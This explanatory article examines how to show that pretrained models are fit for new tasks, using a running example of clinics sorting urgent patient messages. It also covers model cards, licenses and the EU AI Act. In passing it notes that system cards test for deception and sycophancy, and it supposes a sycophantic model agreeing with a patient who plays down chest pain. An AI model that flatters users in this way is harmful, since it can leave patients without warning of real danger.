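# Fitness-for-purpose arguments for using pretrained models on new tasks

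## What it means for a pretrained model to be fit for a purpose

A fitness-for-purpose argument is reasoning and evidence that a tool is good enough for a stated use, by stated users, under stated conditions. Here the tool is a pretrained model, a machine learning model trained on broad data before anyone has chosen the particular task it will do. The best known are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Developers train these models on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then train them further to follow instructions. Hospitals, banks and software firms later use them for particular jobs (downstream tasks) that the developers may never have trained or tested them for.

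In an invented example, a group of clinics wants a general language model to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. About 2% of the messages are urgent, and the clinics will accept a system only if it misses fewer than 1% of those. Out of 10,000 messages, about 200 would be urgent, and the system could mark at most one of them as routine. Researchers have tested language models on very similar work with real patient messages.

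### How a general model comes to do a new task

Prompting takes less work than any other way of using a pretrained model on a new task. Somebody writes instructions in ordinary language, and the model processes them together with the input, while its parameters stay the same. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025) prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify messages from a health system in central Illinois. They described an assistant that sorts patients' notes to their healthcare providers, and told the model to answer yes if a message was medically urgent and no otherwise. GPT-4o labeled 90% of the messages correctly.

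Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task, adjusting its parameters to make the desired answers more likely. Shifa and colleagues labeled 280 messages with physicians' help. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on nine tenths of the messages, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had served as the test set. The accuracy of its urgency ratings averaged 97.5%.

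A third possibility is to leave the pretrained model unchanged and use it only to turn text into numbers. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran patient messages through sentence-BERT, a small pretrained language model that represents each message as a list of 768 numbers. They then used 570 physician-labeled messages to train a separate classifier to learn which patterns in those numbers go with a medical hazard.

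A score obtained in any of these ways reflects both the quality of the model and the quality of its adaptation. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) points out that two models may therefore score differently merely because people adapted them differently. The effect can be large. In the Illinois results, GPT-4o gave the correct urgency and all the correct category labels for 24% of messages when prompted and 97.8% after fine-tuning.

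Even 97.5% accuracy on urgency would be weak evidence that the model is fit for the clinics' use. If 2% of their messages are urgent, a program that labels every message "routine" is 98% accurate but misses every urgent one.

### Capability and fitness

A pretrained model is fit for a purpose when it does the task well enough for its intended users, under their conditions of use, given the consequences of its errors. This requires more than capability, which *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), following the International AI Safety Report, defines as the range of tasks a system can perform and how proficiently it performs them.

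A model that performs well when tested alone may not help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some used one of three language models, all now old (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message in 16 of them omitted information the model needed. Participants also often left correct suggestions from the conversation out of their final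 answers.

Newer models had similar trouble in the study closest to the clinics' problem. Basu and colleagues collected 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes, excluding purely administrative ones. Three physicians reviewed each message, and 165 (8.2%) were judged to describe a hazard. The study also used 41 cases scripted by physicians, 27 of them hazards. With a prompt that emphasized safety, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 22 of the 27 scripted hazards and GPT-5.5 caught 23, but they caught only 49 (30%) and 53 (32%) of the 165 real ones. The real messages were shorter and far more colloquial. When eight similar, labeled messages were added to the prompt, both models caught all 27 scripted hazards, but their detection rates on the real ones fell to 22% and 26%. Tuning the system on scripted cases would therefore have made it worse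 on real messages.

Twenty-seven hazards is a small number, and the poor results may not be due only to the general models. Classifiers that the team trained on labeled messages from the same service ranked hazardous messages above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance would. The messages may be partly responsible, since they can contain little information. Whatever the reason, a system that misses two hazards in three is unfit to sort a clinic's messages without human review.

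How much harm an error does depends on how the system's output is used. Basu and colleagues set targets in advance for two uses. A system working without a physician had to catch at least 80% of hazards and clear at least 80% of harmless messages, and nothing they tried did both. A system whose alerts all go to a clinician only had to catch a minimum share of hazards. A simple classifier based on word frequencies met that second target, so it passed as a first screen but not as a replacement for the clinician. It caught 85.5% of hazards, though it raised 729 alerts per 1,000 messages.

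### Adequacy for purpose

The clearest philosophical statement of this idea is Wendy Parker's *Model Evaluation* (2020), which is about scientific models. Parker notes that scientists often say observations "confirm" a model. Most models contain simplifications that their makers know to be false, so it makes little sense to confirm the model as a whole. Calling a model confirmed is also risky, because people then trust its other results. Parker proposes instead to test the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Her examples are climate simulations and laboratory mice, but she intends her definitions to cover other tools too.

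She defines adequacy in two senses. A model is adequate in an instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate in a type of use if people are very likely to achieve the purpose across uses of that type. How likely success must be depends on how much the purpose matters. A sales demonstration in which a model flags a description of a heart attack shows adequacy in an instance, but the clinics need adequacy in a type of use.

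Specifying a type of use takes more than naming the task. The model has to suit five things jointly. Parker illustrates this with a model that forecasts storm surges, the local rises in sea level that hurricanes cause.

| | Storm-surge forecasting | Sorting messages (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Sea level along the US coast | The medical need behind each message |
| User | Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center | Clinic staff who act on the labels |
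| Method | A set procedure for producing forecasts | The prompt, and the order in which staff read the messages |
| Circumstances | A climate like today's, no power cuts | These patients, writing as they usually write |
| Purpose | Predict whether the surge will pass hazardous levels within 48 hours | Flag urgent messages, missing fewer than 1% |

On her account, fitness is adequacy that comes in degrees. When people can achieve a purpose to different degrees, she ranks the outcomes from barely acceptable to the best anyone wants. A tool is fitter if it reliably reaches a higher rank. The clinics' 1% limit marks the lowest rank. A system that missed 0.2% of urgent messages would be fitter than one that missed 0.9%, though both would be adequate.

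The five elements also interact. Parker notes that a simulation may contain a simplification that amplifies errors in its starting data, yet succeed when scientists estimate that data another way. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a close parallel in medicine. In a 2024 trial of diagnostic reasoning, GPT-4 alone outscored physicians using conventional resources by 16 points, but physicians with access to GPT-4 outscored the same group by only 2, a difference that chance could explain. A follow-up trial used the same model and cases, but had the clinician and the AI system assess each case separately before the system combined the two assessments. Clinicians then reached 82–85% accuracy, against 75% with conventional resources, and the gain came from the way they worked with the model.

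One objection to this view is that evaluators who must consider a model, its users and its surroundings together will often be unable to reach a verdict. The philosopher Joel Katzav made this complaint about climate models. Parker answers that an evaluator can fall back on a related purpose that is easier to achieve, such as showing what might happen instead of what will. Similarly, a clinic that cannot show that a model is fit to sort messages unsupervised can ask whether it would serve as a first screen. A second objection is that, on this view, good models get blamed for other people's mistakes. Parker replies that the model is judged unfit only for that use, and that the remedy may well be to change the method. This helps deployers, who can often change only the prompt and the workflow.

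### When the task comes last

For most of the history of machine learning, developers chose a task before training a model for it. A team that wanted a car to recognize pedestrians collected images of pedestrians, trained a model on some and tested it on others. Habli and colleagues call such a model purpose-specific, and a safety argument for one depends heavily on justifying the choice of training and test data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) observed that evaluation had developed around such models, and suggested evaluating general models both directly and by the performance of many versions adapted to particular tasks.

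The developer of a general model builds it without considering the final system it will be part of, and the deployer chooses the task later. This removes much of what Parker calls evidence from construction. A scientist who learns that a climate model has no moving ocean can immediately reject it for studying ocean currents. A clinic can seldom do the same with a general model, because developers rarely release the training data, and clinic staff could not tell from a list of billions of parameters whether the model recognizes a stroke described in a misspelled text message. Published scores only partly make up for the missing evidence. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022) distinguishes evaluations of a learning method from evaluations of a possible application, and a deployer needs an evaluation of its own application.

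Knowledge about the system is spread across several parties. The developer, which trains and releases the model, knows or could find out what went into the training and which tests the model failed. An integrator builds a product on someone else's model. In the example, this might be a software company that writes the prompt and connects the model to the clinics' inbox. It knows how the model was adapted but often doesn't know the training data or the patients. The clinics are the deployers, the organizations that use the product, and they know who writes to them and what a missed message can lead to. Patients carry most of the risk and usually know the least about the system. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) consider one kind of harm, unfair treatment, in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They argue that the organizations closest to the real setting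 should run local evaluations and keep monitoring, because suppliers of general models have a limited ability to foresee later uses.

This scattering raises a harder problem for Parker's view. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extended that view from models to scientific data. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, replied with a case from microbiome research, arguing that when some people generate data and others use them, adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluation. Wallis is writing about data, but pretrained models separate makers from users at least as sharply. A developer cannot judge adequacy for a purpose it has never heard of, and a deployer can do so only by combining what others disclose with what it finds out itself.

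### The argument in five steps

Parker observes that evaluators often collect several kinds of evidence without explaining why they are enough together. One way to write down that explanation is an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each claim to its evidence. For a pretrained model on a new task, the reasoning has five steps.

1. Define the use. The clinics must say who sends the messages, who reads the labels, what happens to each pile and which errors they can accept. The limit on missed messages cannot stand alone, because a system that marked everything urgent would satisfy it and save no work. They also need a ceiling on false alarms.

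2. See what the developer says. Developers publish intended uses and limits in model cards, the short documents that accompany a model, and in their terms of use. A statement that rules out medical triage would not prove the model bad at it, but the clinics would have to answer it.

3. Weigh inherited evidence, meaning test results that others obtained on other tasks or in other places. Parker calls this indirect testing. Her example is a model of how radioactive material would spread from a reactor: success over simple terrain lends only weak support where the terrain is complex. For the clinics such evidence counsels caution. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a 2026 test on scripted respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 did best of three models and still rated 4 of 50 high-risk cases as less urgent than they were.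 *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review of the same year, found rates of such under-triage between 2% and 17.2%. A limit of 1% is ambitious by either yardstick.

4. Test locally, on the clinics' own messages, with the prompt and workflow they mean to use. This is direct testing, and its strength depends on how many cases the sample contains and how well they represent the real traffic. Urgent messages are scarce: 1,000 messages would contain only about 20, far too few to check a 1% limit.

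5. Monitor the system in use. The test describes one version of a model and one period of messages. A new clinic may join the group with patients who write differently, or the developer may replace the model with a newer one, and either change can make the earlier results a poor guide to what the system now misses.

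## How developers state what a model is and is not for

Developers usually state what a model is for in its model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) in response to failures that came to light only after models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers showed that such systems had disproportionately high error rates for darker-skinned women. A company choosing a system could learn little about these errors from the documentation, if there was any.

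### The original proposal

Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to be one or two pages long. Their "Intended Use" section has three fields, each of which helps readers with a different decision.

The developer names the model's task under *primary intended uses* and can define it broadly or narrowly. For example, a plant recognition model might be for plants worldwide or only for those of the Pacific Northwest. Readers can then decide whether their own task fits the description.

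Under *primary intended users*, the developer might name hobbyists or businesses. This field is meant to help readers judge how well the model will handle different kinds of input.

Under *out-of-scope uses*, the developer warns about technology that people might confuse with the model and about related settings where they might try it. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea from warning labels on food and toys. One of their sample warnings is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", where tokens are words or word fragments. The clinics in the running example could check in minutes how many of their patients' messages are that short. Developers can also use the field to recommend a better tool, as in another sample that limits a model to black-and-white images and recommends a different classifier for color ones.

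The intended use also shapes the rest of the model card. A developer has to consider where others will use the model and whom it will affect before deciding which groups of people to report results for. This was straightforward for Mitchell and colleagues' two example models, a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, because each had one task. The developer of a general model has no single task to start from.

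### The CLIP and Whisper cards

CLIP, an OpenAI model from January 2021, measures how well a piece of text matches an image. To classify images with it, a user writes a list of possible labels, and the software turns each label's matching score into a probability:

probability of label *i* = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Here s_i is the score of label *i*, and *n* is the number of labels. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever labels the user chooses. Suppose a photo of a fox scores 20 for "dog" and 18 for "cat". With only those two labels, "dog" gets a probability of 88%. If the user adds "fox", which scores 21, "dog" drops to 26% and "fox" gets 71%. Results with one list of labels may therefore be a poor guide to results with another.

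OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP describes the model as a research output and names AI researchers as its main intended users. It currently puts every deployed use, commercial or not, out of scope. It also advises against uses short of deployment, such as image search in a constrained environment, unless someone has thoroughly tested the model in that domain with a fixed set of classes. When OpenAI's researchers had CLIP sort photos of faces into categories that included crime-related ones and non-human animals, they found significant disparities by race and gender. The disparities shifted when the researchers changed the categories, and this sensitivity explains much of the card's caution.

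OpenAI treats surveillance and facial recognition more strictly, as "always out-of-scope regardless of performance of the model". It explains that using AI for such tasks can be premature "currently" because there are no testing norms or checks to ensure fair use. This reason is weaker than "always", since it implies that the exclusion could end once those norms and checks exist.

OpenAI's card for Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model, is more permissive. OpenAI again names AI researchers as the main intended users, but adds that developers may find Whisper useful for transcription, especially in English. The card puts this under the heading "Evaluated Use" instead of "Intended Use". OpenAI also concedes that once it has released a model, it cannot restrict access to "intended" uses or reasonably define what counts as research.

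The Whisper model card strongly recommends that users evaluate the model in their own context and domain before deploying it. It recommends against using the model in high-risk domains such as decision-making, where inaccurate transcripts can lead to bad outcomes. It also cautions against transcribing people without their consent and calls it inappropriate to classify speakers with the model, particularly to infer human attributes.

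OpenAI discloses further down, among the limitations, that Whisper may produce text that nobody spoke. An organization deciding whether its own use is high-risk needs to know this, because a fluent invented sentence can be harder to notice than a garbled one.

### Four kinds of limit

OpenAI had four different reasons for the limits in these cards, though it did not separate them.

| Reason for the limit | Examples | What could lift it |
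|---|---|---|
| The model does it badly | Counting objects with CLIP; transcribing languages for which Whisper had little training data | Better results from a newer or adapted version |
| Nobody has tested it properly | Using CLIP in languages other than English; working out who spoke when with Whisper | A sound test on the task |
| The stakes are too high | Using Whisper in decision-making | Evidence that errors are rare enough, or that people catch them |
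| The use is wrong in itself | Transcribing people without their consent | No test result |

If a developer advises against a use only because it is untested, that reason no longer applies once somebody tests it well, though the test may show that the model does the task badly. Fine-tuning may then help. For example, the Whisper card links to a guide to fine-tuning the model on as little as five hours of labeled speech, which can improve its results in a particular language.

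When the stakes are high, a deployer needs more evidence, including evidence that serious errors are rare enough given the harm they do. A good average score does not show this. Changing how a model is used in the workflow can also make it suitable. In the study by Basu and colleagues, a simple classifier failed as a replacement for a clinician but passed as a first screen, so a limit that rules out replacing a clinician does not necessarily rule out screening.

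Accuracy does not justify a use that is wrong in itself, and greater accuracy may do harm. For example, a surveillance system that recognizes more people intrudes on more of them. Transcribing people with their consent would be acceptable, but that is a different use from transcribing them without consent, which OpenAI warned against.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer excludes a use because it is untested or because it is inappropriate. OpenAI cites the state of testing as its reason for excluding surveillance from CLIP's uses, although the exclusion reads like a moral judgment. In a single sentence about Whisper, OpenAI calls classification both unevaluated and inappropriate. OpenAI also excludes all deployment of CLIP because tests are missing, but it makes an exception for thorough testing only for uses short of deployment. If a company tested CLIP well before deploying it, OpenAI's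 wording would still exclude that use, even though the company had addressed the reason for the exclusion. Whether the wording binds the company is a question of law and contract.

Other developers also mix their reasons for excluding uses. In *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2024) read and coded 265 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models. They recorded 87 statements about out-of-scope uses, about 53% of which concerned critical tasks. For instance, the card of a model that predicts personality from text includes a warning against using it for critical decisions in employment, education or legal matters. Another 31% concerned deployment. The developers of Falcon-180B, a large language model, exclude production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation", so readers know what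 would lift the limit. Separately, Gao and colleagues recorded 82 warnings about malicious use, most often the generation of harmful or offensive content.

About 30% of the suggestions that Gao and colleagues found for reducing risks were to assess the risks of the particular use, and most came without instructions that a software developer could follow. The CLIP card is unusually helpful here because OpenAI at least specifies that the set of classes must be fixed.

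### How often cards contain use limits

Of the 265 documents that Gao and colleagues coded, about 27% named out-of-scope uses. The share among all cards may well be lower, because the researchers selected the 265 from 2,347 documents by keeping those that discussed ethics and removing near-duplicates.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of what developers write in model cards, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it covers the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on October 1, 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. Of these models, 32,111 (43%) had cards, and they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to identify the sections of each card and software to group sentences by theme. They found a limitations section in 17.4% of the cards. Of the sections on uses that developers had filled in, 8.1% mentioned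 misuse or out-of-scope use. Among the 100 most downloaded models, these figures were 39% and 44.6%.

Almost all popular models now have cards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found cards for 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. But many cards contain little. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026), which needed detailed cards for its study, found cards for 993 of 1,000 popular models, but only 231 were in English and had at least 1,000 words of description. Length is a crude measure, but a much shorter card has little room to describe a use, its limits and the evidence for them.

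One reason developers don't write more is that nobody makes them. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) noted in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that Hugging Face displayed each model's introductory file as its "model card" without checking its contents. The commercial reward for writing a good card is also uncertain. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse ones or none. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, while the other 26 did no better than similar models without new cards. Downloads also don't measure whether users followed the cards' advice.

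Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words their 500 models' cards contained, and that the developer's identity mattered more. This is compatible with the earlier finding that the top 100 cards were fuller, because Liang and colleagues compared those cards with tens of thousands of obscure ones.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) report a higher figure, with roughly 60% of 100 Hugging Face cards making some mention of out-of-scope uses. They chose cards to cover many types of model and counted even superficial mentions, so the difference from the 2022 figures may reflect the method more than any improvement. They also found usage information under 97 different section names, so a deployer comparing models cannot rely on searching for one heading.

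Software has the same difficulty, which affects organizations that want an automatic inventory of the AI components they use (an AI bill of materials). For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman generated machine-readable records for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The field for intended use was empty in every record.

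That zero does not mean no developer had stated an intended use. The CLIP card has a section headed "Intended Use", and its model has millions of downloads a month, far above the study's threshold. The researchers measured the output of one tool, from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, and they acknowledge that its extraction method may affect which fields appear. The tool also left the fields for ethical considerations and performance metrics empty in every record, although many cards contain both. An organization relying on these records would therefore find no intended uses, even where a developer had described them in prose.

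Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open-source models. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) reports a search for mentions of the Act in about 4.2 million Hugging Face cards for models, datasets and applications. Two coders labeled every match, and 1,394 cards referred to the Act. Of these, 1,012 were model cards, or about one model card in 2,000.

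About 94% of those model cards contained a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually a sentence or a paragraph long. Some owners said their model complied, while others assigned responsibility to its users. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that owners write more about who is responsible than about how to comply. The low count is weak evidence of noncompliance, because developers may be meeting their duties without naming the Act or documenting them elsewhere. But assigning responsibility to users gives a deployer no evidence that the model suits the deployer's task.

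### Cards for recent general models

For their most capable models, developers often publish longer documents called system cards, which also cover the safeguards around a model. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation of five models current in late 2025. They found that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety evaluations, which covered biological risks, cyberattacks, deception and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). Anthropic's documents for Claude 4.5 described the whole system in the most detail and included the risks of letting the model act on its own. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety tests.

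The researchers' summaries do not mention intended use for any of the five, which also included Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4.1. The summaries cover only what stood out, so the developers may still have stated it. The researchers set similar priorities in their scoring scheme, where they gave intended use 10% of the total score, with 3% for out-of-scope uses, and critical risks and safety evaluations a combined 45%.

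Similar evidence exists for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chae and colleagues searched the documentation of their 500 models for words associated with various risks. They found words related to information security for 288 models and to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers for 256, but words related to harmful bias, which had worried Mitchell and colleagues most, for only 183. A single word was enough to count, so these figures show which subjects come up, not how thoroughly developers treat them.

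Attention does seem to have moved toward dangerous capabilities, which is a loss for deployers if it leaves them with less information about ordinary use. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities wants to know the most that a model can do, for example whether it could help someone make a weapon. The clinics want to know how often it fails at a routine task such as spotting urgent messages, and a model that is alarmingly good at chemistry could still miss one in ten of those.

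Some safety tests bear on fitness. A sycophantic model might go along with a patient who plays down chest pain, and a model that invents facts is dangerous in almost any clinical use. Yet when Mamirov and colleagues had three language models score the documentation of 50 models from web search results, developers lost 124 of a possible 200 points for gaps in their reporting on invented facts. Some of the missing information may exist but not have appeared in the search results.

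Developers have also moved some of their use limits into separate acceptable use policies. Meta includes its policy in the Llama license, and Google refers to one in the cards of its open-weight Gemma models. Chae and colleagues found a reference to such a policy in only 106 of the 500 cards. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy but does not mention it in the models' cards or licenses, so a company that reads everything that comes with a Qwen model will not learn that the policy exists.

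### Whether a general model has an intended use

It may be unfair to expect a precise statement of intended use from a developer that trains a model for no particular task. Such a developer has no specific use in mind, so anything it writes will be either too vague to help or a guess about other people's plans. Mitchell and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They allowed intended uses of any breadth and suggested that a developer who had built a model simply to label images should say so. This advice is honest, but a stated use of "processing text" would not help a clinic judge whether a model is suitable for handling urgent messages.

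Developers would do better to report what they have evaluated, since they cannot foresee every task but do know which languages and kinds of input they tested and where the model failed. OpenAI partly does this in the "Evaluated Use" section of the Whisper card. It reports that Whisper does well in about ten languages and that OpenAI has not robustly evaluated the model for identifying speakers. These statements would be useful even to a deployer whose task OpenAI had not foreseen.

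Whoever chooses the task can state the intended use. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) proposes "prompt cards" for applications built by writing instructions for a general model. Its example is a chat application about the skills of Premier League soccer players in the 2017–18 season. In its card, the makers describe the main use as educational and rule out professional scouting, partly because the data are out of date but mainly because the application's abilities are too limited. They also recommend recording exactly which language model an application runs on, since an update may change its behavior.

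For the clinics, the software company that writes the prompt would prepare such a card. It could specify that the model is to be used for adult patients writing in English, with a nurse reading every message marked routine before the end of the day. This card would supplement the developer's card but not replace it, because the company doesn't know everything the developer knows. Chae and colleagues point out that many models are trained on the output of other models and that developers rarely disclose this in a standard way, so companies that later use a model often cannot tell where its tendency toward caution or refusal comes from.

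No developer can list every unsuitable use of a general model, so a use's absence from the list doesn't show whether the model is suitable for it. If a model card contains nothing about medical triage, a clinic can't conclude from that omission that the model is fit for triage, or that anyone has checked.

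## What stated limits require in law and contract

A use limit in a model card is advice unless deployers have agreed to follow it or a law requires them to. Whether a warning is binding can therefore depend on where the developer puts it.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What can happen to a deployer who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation in a model card | Nobody, unless a contract or law refers to it | Usually nothing, though it may count as carelessness if someone is harmed |
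| Usage policy for paid access | Customers who accepted the terms | The developer closes the account or sues for breach |
| License with use restrictions | Whoever accepts the license and, on paper, everyone who later receives the model | The developer ends the license or sues |
| Statute | Everyone the law covers | Fines, orders to stop, claims for damages |

Private limits are easiest to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers and customers pay to use it over the internet. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that such a developer can cut off a customer who breaks the terms, without going to court. Detecting violations is harder, because the developer may have to examine confidential data.

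A model can also do things its developer's terms prohibit. Henderson and Lemley found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the terms ruled out professional advice. The clinics therefore can't assume that a developer permits medical use just because its model answers medical questions.

### A permissive license and a restrictive card

The model card for CLIP, OpenAI's image model, excludes every deployed use. But OpenAI released CLIP under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work "without restriction" as long as they keep the copyright and license notice. The license doesn't mention the card, so a retailer that runs its product search on CLIP goes against OpenAI's advice but doesn't break the license.

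Even the card's advice is not entirely consistent. Near the top, OpenAI says more mildly that researchers who want to deploy models like CLIP will first need to study their capabilities in the specific context.

Chae and colleagues found permissive licenses on 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models. If a developer added "not for medical use" to such a license, it would no longer meet the standard definition of open source, which forbids discrimination against fields of endeavor. A separate usage policy may not bind users. The Apache 2.0 license, which covered 223 of the 500 models, grants broad rights and lists all the conditions for passing the model on, so Chae and colleagues think it leaves no room for limits on use. They also say US courts have generally been skeptical of terms that users could find only by following a link. This makes it doubtful that Alibaba's usage policy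 for its Qwen models binds people who download them, since the model cards and licenses don't mention the policy.

### Licenses that restrict use

Some developers put the limits in the license, as behavioral use clauses that list what a user may not do with the model. BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM, forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) studied more than 300 licenses written with a public tool that offered 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones. The most popular clauses concerned deception, breaking the law and malware.

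Most clauses of this kind are about bad intentions, so a hospital that used a model in good faith for a task the model does badly would break few of them. Some clauses apply regardless of intent, such as BigScience's prohibition on using its model for medical advice.

McDuff and colleagues also looked at 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a license. About 12% of the licensed models had behavioral use clauses, and 61.5% had conventional open-source licenses.

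A use-restricted license is meant to bind everyone who receives the model, as with Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover Gemma models before Gemma 4. If the software company in the running example fine-tunes one of these models on patients' messages and supplies it to the clinics, it must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in its contract with the clinics and give them a copy of Google's terms. The same applies if the company uses Gemma's output to train a different model to perform similarly.

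If the company breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and the company must then delete all its copies of the model. The company could enforce its own contract against the clinics. Google might also try to act against the clinics directly, since its terms state that anyone who uses Gemma accepts them. The patients aren't parties to any of these contracts, so they ordinarily couldn't sue for breach if a forbidden use harmed them.

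Google has since abandoned this approach. It released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on April 2, 2026, and promised developers in its announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), that they could build without having "to navigate prescriptive terms of service". The Chinese company DeepSeek had already made a similar change between its V3 and R1 models, as McDuff and colleagues note. The image generator Stable Diffusion went from a restricted license to an open-source one and back.

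### Whether courts would enforce the restrictions

Henderson and Lemley doubt that most of these restrictions would hold up in a US court. They start from open-source licenses, which let people copy copyrighted code on certain conditions. Anyone who breaks the conditions loses that permission and infringes the copyright. But US copyright law requires a human author, and an automated process sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, users don't need a license to copy them, so the developer has no permission to withdraw.

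The developer could still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create a kind of private copyright. US appeals courts disagree about how far this goes. Contracts also bind only the people who enter into them, so if someone downloads a restricted model and uploads it elsewhere without the terms, the next user isn't bound. Henderson and Lemley think other laws offer little help. For instance, the Supreme Court narrowed the federal anti-hacking statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and merely breaking a public website's terms no longer violates it.

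When Henderson and Lemley wrote in December 2024, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. Developers had obvious opportunities to sue, since people were using openly released image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the licenses typically prohibited. San Francisco's city attorney did sue over such images. The lack of developer lawsuits is only indirect evidence that the terms are weak. Henderson and Lemley suggest that developers that collect training data from other people's websites may not want to help establish that terms of use are enforceable.

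The best reply is that these objections matter less for the deployers who most need to show fitness. A hospital or bank is easy to identify, often has a direct contract with its supplier, and has good reason to avoid becoming the test case. Henderson and Lemley concede that highly specific terms against harmful uses might survive in court, and that corporate users may comply to avoid expensive litigation.

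McDuff and colleagues, who support use-restricted licenses, acknowledge that courts have not tested the clauses and that tools for tracking compliance are "severely lacking". They want better tools, including digital fingerprints that would identify copied models. Until such tools exist, a license will do little to stop an anonymous user who wants to cause harm. The clinics are different because their lawyers will probably read the license before they sign.

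People also disagree about whether developers should have the power to restrict uses through their terms. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses, because companies write their terms without public oversight and may also forbid useful ones. They say blanket bans on using AI for medical diagnosis are arguably harmful, particularly if many developers adopt them.

### Purpose under the EU AI Act

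The European Union's AI Act applies whether or not anyone has accepted a license. It has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems, the products people build with models. Under the Act, a provider is an organization that develops either one and puts it on the market. In the running example, the developer is the provider of the model, and the software company is the provider of the message-sorting system.

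A system's **intended purpose** is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Regulators identify this purpose from the instructions, the technical documentation, and the provider's advertising and sales statements. A company therefore can't safely write "not for medical use" in the manual while promoting the product to hospitals. The intended purpose largely determines whether a system is high-risk, a category that includes systems for screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness.

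**Reasonably foreseeable misuse** is use outside the intended purpose that can result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. The provider of a high-risk system has to assess the risks of such misuse as well as those of proper use. Suppose the software company's instructions require a nurse to read every message that the system marks routine. If busy nurses will predictably stop doing so, the company must still assess that risk, even though its instructions forbid skipping messages.

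Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give integrators enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. This information must include, among other items, the model's intended tasks, the kinds of systems it can be part of, any usage policy, the license, and the type and origin of the training data. The Act's list doesn't include results of tests on particular tasks. The provider must also prepare technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

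**Change of purpose.** Under the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes a provider if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a company that used a general chat assistant to rank job applicants, a use the assistant's provider never intended, would take on the duties of a high-risk provider. These duties include risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements (Teichmann, 2026, *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*).

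The assistant's original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This limit legally protects the original provider, because a deployer that disregards it takes on a provider's duties and can't demand the original provider's help with them.

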